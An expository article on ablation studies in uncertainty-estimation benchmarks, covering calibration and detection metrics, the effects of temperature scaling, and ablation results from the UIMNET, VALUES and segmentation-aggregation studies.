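# Ablation Studies in Uncertainty-Estimation Benchmarks

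## What uncertainty benchmarks measure and what an ablation changes

An uncertainty-estimation benchmark is a standard test of whether a machine-learning model's confidence matches its reliability. The model is usually a classifier, which assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes and gives its choice a confidence between 0 and 1. Researchers check whether answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right about nine times in ten, and whether confidence drops on inputs unlike anything in the training data. The same tests work for language models, which answer questions instead of choosing classes.

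An ablation study repeats an experiment with something removed or changed to learn how much the result depended on it. In most of machine learning, that something is a component of the model. In a benchmark ablation, researchers change one or more conditions of the benchmark and run it again with the rest held fixed. Those conditions can include a set of test images or a scoring rule, as well as model components such as a network layer.

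### The benchmark as a chain

A typical benchmark score depends on nine choices, and an ablation changes one of them.

| Link | What it is | A change an ablation might make |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The labelled examples the model learns from | Leave out some classes |
| Augmentation | Random edits to training inputs, such as crops and flips | Switch off the colour edits |
| Architecture | The layout of the network | 18 layers instead of 50 |
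| Training method | The loss function and the optimiser's settings | A weaker penalty on large weights |
| Confidence score | The formula that turns the model's output into one number | Entropy instead of the largest class probability |
| Post-hoc calibration | A correction to the confidence after training | No correction |
| Test data | The inputs for the evaluation | The same objects on new backgrounds |
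| Correctness rule | What counts as a right answer, or as a foreign input | A stricter grader |
| Metric | The formula that condenses everything into a score | A different number of bins |

The links in the middle of the chain need some notation. For each class $k$ the network puts out a raw score, the logit $z_k$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

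The largest of these is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the usual baseline for confidence. $T$ is the temperature, which is 1 by default. Raising it flattens the probabilities, and lowering it sharpens them. In temperature scaling, after training a model, researchers choose the single $T$ that best fits the labels of held-out data. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, stress that this never changes which class has the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same. They also prove that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property.

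*A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) specifies the later steps more carefully than most papers. Its protocol fits one temperature per model and seed on a separate 5% of the data, uses MSP from the unscaled logits as the main score, and keeps all foreign images out of training, checkpoint selection and temperature fitting. It reports raw and temperature-scaled results separately.

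Holding the other links fixed means holding the recipe fixed, but the outputs still change. A new training method produces a new model, which makes different mistakes on the same test images.

### Calibration and how to score it

A model has good calibration when its stated confidence agrees with the observed rate of correct answers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the ideal as

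$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class, $y$ the true one and $\hat{p}$ the confidence. Of a hundred answers at confidence 0.8, eighty should be right.

Nobody can check this directly on a finite test set, since confidence is continuous and hardly any two answers share exactly the same value. The usual remedy is to sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare averages. Expected calibration error (ECE) does this with $M$ bins of equal width:

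$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ the number in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and mean confidence.

Take 100 predictions. Sixty have confidence 0.9, and 48 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.8. The other forty have confidence 0.6, and 26 are right, an accuracy of 0.65. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so

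$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08.$$

The model is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other. The absolute value keeps these two errors from cancelling between bins, but errors can still cancel within a bin, which is one reason any description of the metric should include the number of bins.

Papers often report the Brier score and negative log-likelihood beside ECE. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. With many classes, a common version sums the squared differences over all class probabilities. Negative log-likelihood is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true class. Both scores depend on calibration and on how well the probabilities separate likely successes from likely failures, so a change in either score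 has more than one possible cause.

### Detection and how to score it

The other family of tests measures whether confidence is ordered correctly, with lower values on the inputs where it should be lower. There are two common ways to define those inputs.

In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, researchers mix in-distribution (ID) test inputs, which come from the same source as the training data, with inputs from a different source and check whether the score separates them. Often the OOD inputs show classes that were absent from training, and the task is then called new-class detection. In failure detection, the target is the model's own mistakes, whatever their cause. The practice of using MSP for both tasks goes back to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) and has made them easy to confuse.

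Failure detection and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection can call for opposite decisions about the same image. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that separates apes from bears. If the classifier correctly labels an ape of a breed missing from the training photographs, a failure detector should accept the answer, while an OOD detector may have to flag the image. If the classifier mistakes an ordinary bear for an ape, the standard OOD protocol still gives credit for accepting the image.

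For either task the most common metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-)$$

AUROC is 0.5 at chance and 1 with perfect separation. Suppose a model gives five answers. The three right ones have confidences 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and the two wrong ones have 0.70 and 0.40. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs of a right and a wrong answer, all except 0.60 against 0.70, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

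FPR95 measures performance at a single threshold instead of over the whole ranking. With the threshold set so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs it also accepts. If it accepts 60 of 200 OOD images, FPR95 is 30%. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) defines it this way. *What Information Matters?* (2026) reverses the roles, setting the threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs and measuring the share of ID inputs wrongly rejected. Lower is better under both definitions, but the same scores can give quite different values, so FPR95 figures from two papers are comparable only if both papers count the same class, ID or OOD, as positive.

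Another problem with failure detection, especially in ablations, is that the positives and negatives are the model's own right and wrong answers, so anything that changes the model changes the test. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a method can make a classifier less accurate and still score better, because the extra mistakes may be easy to detect. Suppose a model makes 10 mistakes in 100 answers, and a mistake gets lower confidence than a random correct answer 70% of the time, so AUROC is 0.70. A variant makes the same 10 mistakes, which are just as hard to detect, plus 20 that get lower confidence than every correct answer. AUROC rises to (10 × 0.70 + 20 × 1.00) / 30 = 0.90, while accuracy drops from 90% to 70%.

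Their remedy is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). It is calculated by accepting answers one at a time, from most to least confident, and averaging the error rates among the accepted answers at each step. In the five-answer example, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, so the AURC is about 0.20. Lower is better, and additional mistakes now worsen the score even when they are easy to find.

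### Why calibration can move while detection stands still

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. Applying a strictly increasing function $g$ to every score preserves that order, since $g(a) > g(b)$ exactly when $a > b$. This leaves AUROC unchanged, along with AURC and FPR95, whose threshold moves with the scores. It can still raise or lower ECE, which depends on the values of the scores.

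The 100 predictions from the ECE example show this. Leave all the answers alone and replace only the two confidence values:

| Confidence of the 60 / of the 40 | ECE | Brier score | AUROC (right against wrong answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 / 0.60 (original) | 0.080 | 0.194 | 0.594 |
| 0.80 / 0.65 (matched to accuracy) | 0 | 0.187 | 0.594 |
| 0.81 / 0.36 (original squared) | 0.122 | 0.221 | 0.594 |
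| 0.74 / 0.74 (overall accuracy for everyone) | 0 | 0.192 | 0.500 |

The scores in the second row are perfectly calibrated but still poor at identifying mistakes. In the last row, the map is no longer strictly increasing. It merges the two groups, which removes the ranking, so AUROC falls to chance even though ECE is zero.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, and two papers draw opposite conclusions from this. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) sets out the property formally and treats it as disqualifying, because an autonomous system that acts on a reported confidence of 0.9 needs that value to be meaningful. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC for the same property, since the confidence that language models report in words is often on the wrong scale but may still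 rank answers sensibly. Each is right about its own use. Only the order matters if a person will review the least certain tenth of the answers, but the values also matter if software acts whenever confidence exceeds 0.8.

This split appears in published results. Song, Li and Liu (2026), in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, estimate, while a language model is still working on a mathematics problem, how likely it is to reach the right answer. On competition problems from AIME 2025, their simplest tracker improved the Brier score by 0.182 over a moving-average baseline, but its AUROC was 0.107 below that of the best baseline. In the experiments of *ECUAS$_n$* (2026), recalibration often cut ECE sharply but left AURC almost unchanged. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, likewise conclude that order-preserving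 calibration does little for classifiers that abstain when unsure, because it rarely changes which inputs they reject first. An ablation of the calibration link can therefore change one metric greatly and leave another unchanged without the two results contradicting each other.

Temperature scaling is the awkward case. Many papers treat it as order-preserving, *ECUAS$_n$* among them. With two classes it is: MSP then depends only on the gap between the two logits, and dividing every gap by the same $T$ keeps them in order. With more classes the order of classes *within* an input is safe, but the order of confidence *across* inputs is not. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example that anyone can check with a calculator:

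| Image | Class probabilities at T = 1 | MSP, T = 0.3 | MSP, T = 1 | MSP, T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.594 | 0.450 | 0.328 |
| B | 0.20, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.771 | 0.400 | 0.296 |
| C | 0.30, 0.38, 0.26, 0.06 | 0.575 | 0.380 | 0.299 |

Image A ranks first at the default temperature and B ranks first at 0.3. The order changes because the closest competing class dominates the sum in the softmax at a low temperature, and A has a close competitor at 0.40. At a high temperature, all the competing classes contribute, so B, which has three at 0.20, drops to last place.

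The size of the effect depends on how far $T$ moves. At extreme settings it is large, and its direction varies with the task. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that a temperature of about 15 lowered the AUROC for right versus wrong answers from 0.841 to 0.789, averaged over 10 seeds (a seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run). In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), however, a large temperature made foreign images easier to detect, and the gain levelled off above roughly 100. It is therefore sound practice to list raw and scaled results separately, as the ultrasound audit does.

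Rounding can also create ties without anyone noticing. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so they round a very confident network's probabilities to exactly 1 when they are close enough to it. Jaeger and colleagues found that this happened to 82% of the predictions of a vision transformer (a type of image network) on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, at the usual 32-bit precision. With the same network and images, the AUROC for failure detection was 85.85% at 32 bits and 94.90% at 64 bits.

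### Spurious features

None of these metrics shows why a model is confident. The classic worry is that it relies on a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means. For example, a network that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds can do well by learning to recognise water, because ducks and gulls mostly appear in front of water and woodpeckers in front of trees. Researchers built the Waterbirds dataset to provoke this behaviour.

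In the extreme case, a classifier responds only to the background. Suppose the two kinds of bird are equally common and the background matches the bird in 95% of photographs. If the classifier gives every answer a confidence of 0.95, its accuracy is 95% and its ECE is zero. When the same birds are pasted onto backgrounds chosen at random, confidence stays at 0.95, but accuracy falls to 50% and ECE rises to 0.45.

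Reliance on the background also affects out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. An input can be OOD through semantic shift, where the class is new, or through covariate shift, where the class is familiar and only the appearance has changed. A score that tracks the background will tend to accept an unknown species on a familiar lake and flag a familiar gull in a car park. Such a score would do well on a benchmark whose OOD images all come from unfamiliar scenes.

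### Level, ranking and reliance

An ablation can test a claim about how good a method is. Guo and colleagues ran early examples in 2017, varying depth, width, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and batch normalization (a step that rescales the signals inside a network) one at a time. Adding batch normalization to a six-layer network made its calibration worse but slightly improved its accuracy. This finding describes how the two scores changed in networks of that period, and Guo and colleagues were careful not to claim causes.

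A claim about ranking, that one method is better than another, can hold even when every score shifts, as when a harder test set lowers both methods' scores by ten points. The ranking can also flip when the scores hardly move. Post-hoc calibration often causes this. One network may have the larger ECE only because it is uniformly overconfident, which a single temperature can correct. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses temperature scaling to remove this confounder, which can hide trends between models. A comparison of two architectures on ECE should show their ranking both before and after temperature scaling.

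Reliance concerns what a method uses to get its result, and it is the hardest of the three to establish. The background-only classifier had a perfect ECE, so a good level is not evidence about reliance. Beating another method isn't either, if that method also relies on the background. Changing that one feature while leaving the birds alone exposed the classifier. Most ablations are less targeted. Removing an augmentation step may lower the model's accuracy, reduce the variety of images it sees and change the features it learns, all at once. A drop in the score then shows that the step mattered, but not which of these changes caused the drop.

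### Where the word comes from, and two ways to remove a part

Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, used "ablation" in a 1974 tutorial on speech-understanding systems. He took the word from biology, where it means removing part of an organism. Engineers had designed every component of those systems, but it was unclear how much each one contributed to the whole. Ablation can only help answer this if the system still functions with a part removed. If removing any part makes the system collapse, all parts look equally vital and the experiment can't distinguish their contributions. Paxton (1976), in *Experiments In Speech Understanding System Control*, tried every combination of four design choices in a speech system, testing each combination on 60 simulated utterances. Unlike changing one choice at a time from a single starting point, this design can reveal interactions,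 where the effect of one choice depends on the setting of another.

Newell's condition still matters because there are two ways to remove a part from a neural network. One is to delete it from the trained model. The remaining weights were trained with the part in place, so later layers receive signals that never occurred in training, and this mismatch causes some of the damage. The other is to train a new model without the part, which lets the rest of the network adapt and perhaps learn another way to produce the same answers.

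Deleting a part from a trained model and retraining the model without that part can give different results, and both can be correct. Suppose a bird classifier has one branch that processes the background and another that processes the bird's shape. Deleting the background branch might severely reduce the trained model's performance because its final layer relied heavily on that branch. A model trained from scratch without the branch might learn more from shape and score almost as well. The deletion is evidence about what this particular model relies on, while the retraining is evidence about whether the design needs the branch.

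Most benchmark ablations of augmentation, architecture or training data require retraining, but post-hoc steps can be removed without it. In *What classifiers know what they don’t?*, Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021) built three switches into their image benchmark, UIMNET. Two of them, model size and spectral normalization (a limit on how strongly each layer can amplify its input), require new training runs. The third, temperature scaling, is applied after training, so no weights adapt to it and switching it off gives exactly the earlier model.

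## Rerunning a whole benchmark with one component switched

Belghazi and Lopez-Paz ran UIMNET's training methods with every combination of its three switches. Like Paxton's speech experiments, this is a full grid, so it can reveal interactions. The measured effect of each component varies by training method in size and sometimes in direction.

### The UIMNET grid

The photographs come from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz used a pretrained ResNet-18 image network to compute average features for each class. They then repeatedly merged the most similar classes until two large clusters remained, and took 266 classes from one cluster for training and 266 from the other as OOD classes. Using a single dataset avoids the problem that images from a different dataset can be easy to detect just because they were collected or processed differently. However, the training classes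 are nearly all objects, such as airliners and abacuses, while the OOD classes are animals. Photographs of animals tend to have more grass and water, so a score that tracks the background could do well here too.

The benchmark includes eight training methods. The baseline is ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), which minimises the average loss on the training images. Mixup trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion. The soft-label method moves a little of the target probability from the true class to the others. MC dropout switches off random units during testing as well as training, and averages several passes. MIMO (multiple-input, multiple-output) trains one network to classify several images at once, then at test time puts the same image in every input slot and averages the answers. Random network distillation (RND) and orthogonal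 certificates (OC) add a small side network to an ordinary classifier and use its errors as an extra uncertainty score. The eighth method, a radial-basis-function network, never reached competitive results, so the tables cover only the other seven.

For each method the grid requires

$$2 \text{ network sizes} \times 2 \text{ normalization settings} \times 5 \text{ hyperparameter trials} \times 3 \text{ data splits} = 60 \text{ trainings.}$$

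The two sizes are ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. One hyperparameter trial uses the defaults from the method's inventors, and the other four draw settings such as the learning rate at random. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz report results for the trial with the best average log-likelihood on validation images and for an ensemble of all five trials. Their best uncertainty score was the entropy of the class probabilities, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. Unless another score is named, the UIMNET AUROCs below measure how well entropy separates ID from OOD images.

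### Spectral normalization

A network layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Spectral normalization divides this matrix by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. This limits how much the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs.

ResNets also add the output of each block of layers, $g(x)$, back to the block's input, $x$. If $g$ multiplies differences by at most some $c < 1$, then for any two inputs

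$$(1-c)\,\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|(x+g(x))-(x'+g(x'))\| \;\le\; (1+c)\,\|x-x'\|.$$

The upper bound stops the features from jumping when the input barely changes, and the lower bound stops different inputs from ending up with the same features. Without the lower bound, a network might give a photograph of an unknown animal the same features as a familiar armchair, and any score that depends only on the features would be the same for both. With both bounds, the features of unfamiliar images should be further from those of the training images, so several groups expected spectral normalization to improve OOD detection.

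In UIMNET it made almost no difference. These are the AUROCs for single ResNet-50 models before temperature scaling:

| Method | Without spectral normalization | With it |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.869 | 0.858 |
| OC | 0.860 | 0.860 |
| RND | 0.859 | 0.858 |
| MC dropout | 0.859 | 0.861 |
| MIMO | 0.871 | 0.868 |
| Mixup | 0.860 | 0.859 |
| Soft labels | 0.843 | 0.839 |

Belghazi and Lopez-Paz call the effect marginally negative. The largest drop is 0.011, for ERM. When entropy is the score, ERM, OC and RND are the same classifier, because the side networks of OC and RND affect only their own scores. Their AUROCs without spectral normalization should therefore agree, but they range from 0.859 to 0.869. This spread of 0.010 between runs of the same method is about as large as the largest drop. The average drop over all seven methods is only 0.003, and a confidence interval around it would include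 zero.

This result covers spectral normalization combined with scores from the softmax. Methods built around spectral normalization usually combine it with a score that measures distance or density in feature space. UIMNET included such a score, based on fitting a Gaussian to the features of each class, but Belghazi and Lopez-Paz could not get it to work well with 266 classes. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) later tested this combination on ImageNet in a method called deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU). DDU was the worst of 18 methods at telling corrupted photographs from clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.675. However, it differs from the other methods in more than spectral normalization, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of that component.

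### Temperature scaling: main effects and interactions

Belghazi and Lopez-Paz conclude that temperature scaling helps, lowering ECE by up to 30%. The figures for single models without spectral normalization are less favourable:

| Method | ResNet-50, before → after | ResNet-18, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.050 → 0.046 | 0.044 → 0.050 |
| MC dropout | 0.054 → 0.045 | 0.051 → 0.049 |
| OC | 0.054 → 0.044 | 0.046 → 0.052 |
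| RND | 0.053 → 0.044 | 0.045 → 0.050 |
| MIMO | 0.050 → 0.054 | 0.046 → 0.050 |
| Mixup | 0.037 → 0.074 | 0.033 → 0.075 |
| Soft labels | 0.035 → 0.092 | 0.033 → 0.098 |

On ResNet-50, ECE fell for four methods and rose for three. On ResNet-18, it fell only for MC dropout. The 30% improvement comes from ensembles of models trained on softened labels, which started out very badly calibrated.

Statisticians describe such a pattern with main effects and interactions. The main effect of a switch is its average effect over the settings of everything else. An interaction is the amount by which its effect changes when another setting changes. For ERM and mixup on ResNet-50, temperature scaling changed ECE by −0.004 and +0.037, so

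$$\text{main effect} = \frac{-0.004 + 0.037}{2} = 0.0165, \qquad \text{interaction} = 0.037 - (-0.004) = 0.041.$$

The main effect of temperature scaling describes neither mixup nor ERM well. Mixup has the lower ECE before scaling, but ERM has the lower ECE afterwards. The main effect also depends on which methods are averaged. On ResNet-50, temperature scaling raised ECE by about 0.009 on average over all seven methods, but lowered it by about 0.006 when mixup and soft labels were excluded.

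Temperature scaling can do harm when the test images differ from the validation images used to fit the temperature. The fitted temperature minimises the negative log-likelihood on the validation images, so by that measure it can't do worse on them than a temperature of 1, which changes nothing. But the validation images were a held-out tenth of ImageNet's training photographs, while the test images came from a separate set. The test images seem to have been slightly harder, since a threshold that accepted 95% of the validation images accepted only about 94% of the ID test images. A temperature that suits easier images will leave a model overconfident on harder ones. This could account for the small increases on ResNet-18, though perhaps not for all of the jump with soft labels.

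The two mixup ECE figures for ResNet-18 also probably come from different networks. Mixup's accuracy dropped from 0.723 to 0.703 after temperature scaling, which cannot change the predicted class, so the pipeline probably selected a different hyperparameter trial once scaling was on. The soft-label comparison is cleaner. On ResNet-50, its accuracy was 0.763 with and without scaling, and the standard deviation was also unchanged, but ECE still rose from 0.035 to 0.092 after scaling.

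Matching accuracies also help isolate the effect of temperature scaling on OOD detection. On ResNet-50, AUROC rose by 0.002 after scaling for MC dropout, OC and RND, while accuracy stayed the same. On ResNet-18, AUROC fell by 0.001 for ERM, OC and RND. These small shifts are a sign that scaling reordered some images, as in the earlier four-class example.

The order changes because confidence responds to temperature at a different rate for each image. Write $\beta = 1/T$. Then the largest class probability changes according to

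$$\frac{d \ln p_{\max}}{d\beta} = z_{\max} - \sum_j p_j z_j,$$

the gap between the top logit and the average logit, weighted by probability. Two images can have the same confidence and different gaps. Suppose two images both have a top probability of 0.50 in a 266-class problem. The first has one rival class, also at 0.50, and the second has its remaining 0.50 spread evenly over the other 265 classes. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.1 leaves the first image at 0.50 but lowers the second to 0.38. Most images lie between these extremes, and swaps in opposite directions partly cancel, which helps to keep the change in AUROC small. Entropy can change order for the same reason.

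### Network size

Switching from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 was the only change that had a large, consistent effect on OOD detection. For ERM, AUROC rose from 0.811 to 0.869, and the share of OOD images rejected rose from 26% to 38% with the threshold set to accept 95% of validation images. All seven methods gained between 0.046 and 0.058 in AUROC, so the main effect is a fair summary of each method's gain here. These gains were around five times the difference between the three identical classifiers.

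The effect of network size depends on the uncertainty score. When Belghazi and Lopez-Paz replaced entropy with the size of the network's response to small changes in the input, ERM scored 0.552 with the smaller ResNet-18 and 0.545 with the larger ResNet-50. Calibration didn't improve either, as ERM's ECE before scaling was 0.044 on ResNet-18 and 0.050 on ResNet-50. This ablation also can't show which aspect of size matters, because ResNet-50 has more layers, more weights and wider features, and is also more accurate, at 76% against 72%.

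MIMO may be an exception to the uniform benefit. On ResNet-18, a single MIMO model rejected 26% of OOD images, slightly fewer than an ensemble of five ERM models. On ResNet-50, it rejected 40%, against 37.5% for the ensemble. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz take this as a sign that MIMO needs a large network, which makes sense for a method that fits several classifiers into one network. But a single ERM model also rejected more than the ensemble on ResNet-50, at 38%, so MIMO's advantage may be partly due to chance.

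### Four components of a segmentation method

A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, for example to outline a tumour in a scan, so it produces a map of uncertainties. Ranking scans for review requires reducing each map to a single number, and the method of reduction is another component to ablate.

Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *VALUES*, divide an uncertainty method into four components:

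| Component | What they tested |
|---|---|
| Backbone: the network architecture | One architecture per dataset, held fixed |
| Prediction model: how the network produces its predictions | A single network, dropout at test time, an ensemble of five, altered copies of the input (test-time augmentation), and a stochastic segmentation network, which draws several plausible outlines |
| Uncertainty measure: the formula for each pixel | Total, data-related or model-related uncertainty |
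| Aggregation: the step from pixels to one score | The sum over the image, the most uncertain patch, or the mean of all pixels above a threshold |

Data-related uncertainty, also called aleatoric, comes from ambiguity in the image, such as a blurred border that experts would draw differently. Model-related uncertainty, also called epistemic, comes from a lack of relevant training data. A common formula separates them by comparing several predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ for the same pixel:

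$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{data}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{model}}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, $\bar p$ is the average prediction, and $I$, the mutual information, measures how much the predictions disagree. If two networks both give a pixel a 50% chance of being tumour, all the uncertainty counts as data-related. If one gives it a 100% chance and the other 0%, the average is still 50%, but all the uncertainty counts as model-related.

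To check whether the formula works in practice, Kahl and colleagues needed data with known amounts of both kinds of uncertainty. Their toy dataset has three-dimensional spheres and cubes. They blurred the borders and simulated three annotators with different styles, then changed colours, shapes and positions to create unfamiliar cases. Their lung dataset has CT scans of nodules, each outlined by four annotators. Kahl and colleagues trained models on textured or benign nodules and tested them on non-textured or malignant ones. For driving scenes, they trained models on images from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* and tested them on real streets from the Cityscapes dataset. They created ambiguity in the driving scenes by randomly switching a third of the labels in some classes.

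| Test | Expected | Toy | Lung CT | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do data-uncertainty measures track ambiguous labels? | Yes | Yes | Partially | Partially |
| Do model-uncertainty measures also track them? | No | No | Often yes | No |
| Do model-uncertainty measures detect unfamiliar images? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do data-uncertainty measures also detect them? | No | Depends on the ambiguity in the data | Partially | Mostly not |

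The separation works well on the toy data and fails most clearly on the lung scans. Annotators disagree mainly about the borders of nodules, and the model-uncertainty measures respond to those borders as well. The results on the driving scenes are closer to the theory, perhaps because the artificial ambiguity covers whole objects instead of thin edges.

The same tests provided evidence in a dispute about whether test-time augmentation captures data uncertainty or model uncertainty. Two earlier papers had said data uncertainty and another had said model uncertainty, but none had measured it. Kahl and colleagues found that its estimate of model uncertainty behaved much like an ensemble's, which supports the view that it captures model uncertainty.

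For practical tasks, they report each option's main effect, which is its average performance over the settings of the other components, with a standard deviation that shows how much the result varied with those settings. Ensembles were the most robust prediction model. The best aggregation method depended on the data. For choosing which images to annotate next, scoring images by their most uncertain patch worked better than using a threshold on lung scans, while summing over the whole image worked best on driving images. In failure detection under the texture shift, the threshold method worked better on familiar scans and the patch method on unfamiliar ones. For OOD detection on malignant nodules, the aggregation methods differed by more than the standard deviations.

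The choice of aggregation method can undermine a comparison of uncertainty measures. Kahl and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Gonzalez and colleagues proposed a new uncertainty measure for Covid-19 lung scans. The new measure needed no aggregation, while every baseline used a simple average over pixels, so any advantage could come from the measure itself or from averaging that weakened the baselines.

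### How the average hides uncertain regions

Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues (2026), in *Better than Average*, studied aggregation in more detail, using ten test scenarios with cell nuclei, lung nodules, microscopic organisms, street scenes and crops. They computed the uncertainty maps with MC dropout and then changed only the aggregation, so the comparison isolates its effect and no network needed retraining. They saw similar trends when they computed the maps in other ways.

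The usual choice, the average over all pixels, was close to chance at OOD detection in six of the ten scenarios. Averaging can hide a small region of high uncertainty. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, each with an uncertainty of 0.05. In a second image of the same size, 500 neighbouring pixels have an uncertainty of 0.81 because they show an unknown object, and the other 9,500 have 0.01. Both images average 0.05, but the most uncertain patch scores 0.05 in the first and 0.81 in the second.

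Averaging only the pixels above a threshold has a different flaw, which is that an increase in a pixel's uncertainty can lower the image's score. With a threshold of 0.5, an image whose two pixels have uncertainties of 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.9, because only the first pixel counts. If the second pixel's uncertainty rises to 0.6, both count and the score drops to 0.75.

No method was best everywhere, and the ranking changed with the task. The above-threshold average ranked last for OOD detection but did well at failure detection, where many errors lie along uncertain object borders. An average that weights each class by its area was among the best at OOD detection but poor at failure detection, because segmentation errors often occur in small objects, which get little weight. The best method for failure detection averaged only the most uncertain pixels, using the same number of pixels as the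 model had assigned to the foreground.

Guarino and colleagues also combined several aggregation methods. They fitted a statistical distribution to the scores these methods give familiar images, then flagged images with an unusual combination of scores. The combined method was in the top group for OOD detection and competitive for failure detection. It had trouble with OOD detection on two tissue datasets where some single scores worked, and fitting the distribution requires a representative set of familiar images.

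The plain average did very well in one scenario, malignant lung nodules. Malignant nodules are larger, so more of the image's pixels are uncertain. Kahl and colleagues had seen the same link between object size and the sum over the image, so they left the sum out of their lung experiments. A detector that responds to size would probably also flag a large benign nodule, so the good score is weak evidence that it detects malignancy as unfamiliar.

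Guarino and colleagues tested how stable their rankings were by resampling the test images 500 times. This shows how much the rankings depend on which images were in the test set, but not how retraining the networks might change them.

### Do rankings carry over to another dataset?

Mucsányi and colleagues tested how well methods separate data uncertainty from model uncertainty on ordinary photographs. They reimplemented 19 methods and evaluated all of them on CIFAR-10 and all but one on ImageNet, where they left out a method that was unstable and used too much memory. Twelve of the methods estimate both kinds of uncertainty. The rank correlation between the two estimates was at least 0.78 for all twelve on ImageNet and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10.

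Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet's training data. Mucsányi and colleagues used a related formula to estimate this unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the entropy of an ordinary network and the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes. This suggests that the high correlations come more from the formulas and methods than from the photographs. Together with the results on lung scans, it is a good reason to doubt any claim of separation that rests on toy data.

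Mucsányi and colleagues then compared the rankings of methods on the two datasets. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the same order on both, and 0 would mean no relationship. Nine of their 13 measures came out below 0.5:

| Measure | Rank correlation, CIFAR-10 against ImageNet |
|---|---|
| ECE | 0.610 |
| AUROC for right against wrong answers | 0.515 |
| AUROC for corrupted against clean images | 0.368 |
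| Accuracy | 0.220 |
| Agreement with the ambiguity seen by human annotators | 0.084 |

Their conclusion that success on CIFAR-10 is a poor guide to ImageNet is sound advice for anyone choosing a method, but it doesn't show that the dataset alone causes the difference. For CIFAR-10 they trained wide residual networks from scratch, and for ImageNet they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50, so architecture and pretraining changed along with the images. On ImageNet, most methods were also within 0.014 of the ordinary network's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones, and small random differences can reorder scores that close. Comparing rankings from different seeds on the same dataset would show how much of the disagreement between the two datasets is noise.

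The choice of formula also affects these rankings. A method that makes several predictions per image needs a formula to combine them into one score. Mucsányi and colleagues tried 14 formulas and used the best one for each method and task. The shallow ensemble, a single network with several output layers, was the best of these methods at detecting corrupted images, but with the formula that theory recommends, it did no better than an ordinary network. Picking the best of 14 prevents a good method from ranking low because of a poor formula, but it also gives these methods more chances to score well than methods that produce only one score.

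### What retuning does to an ablation

Belghazi and Lopez-Paz found that no method clearly beat ERM on accuracy or calibration, and that most of them scored about the same. They suggest this is because the hyperparameter search lets most methods behave like ERM, which weakens the finding. The search ranges make this plausible. Mixup blends images in random proportions, and at the mildest setting in the search, about three quarters of the blends take at least 95% from one image. MC dropout can switch off as few as 5% of units. MIMO's search includes settings where its inputs almost always receive the same image during training, which makes it close to an ordinary network. The search selects settings by their likelihood on ID images, so it will favour settings like these whenever ordinary training does well. A method might therefore have a distinctive effect on OOD detection at settings that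 the search rejected.

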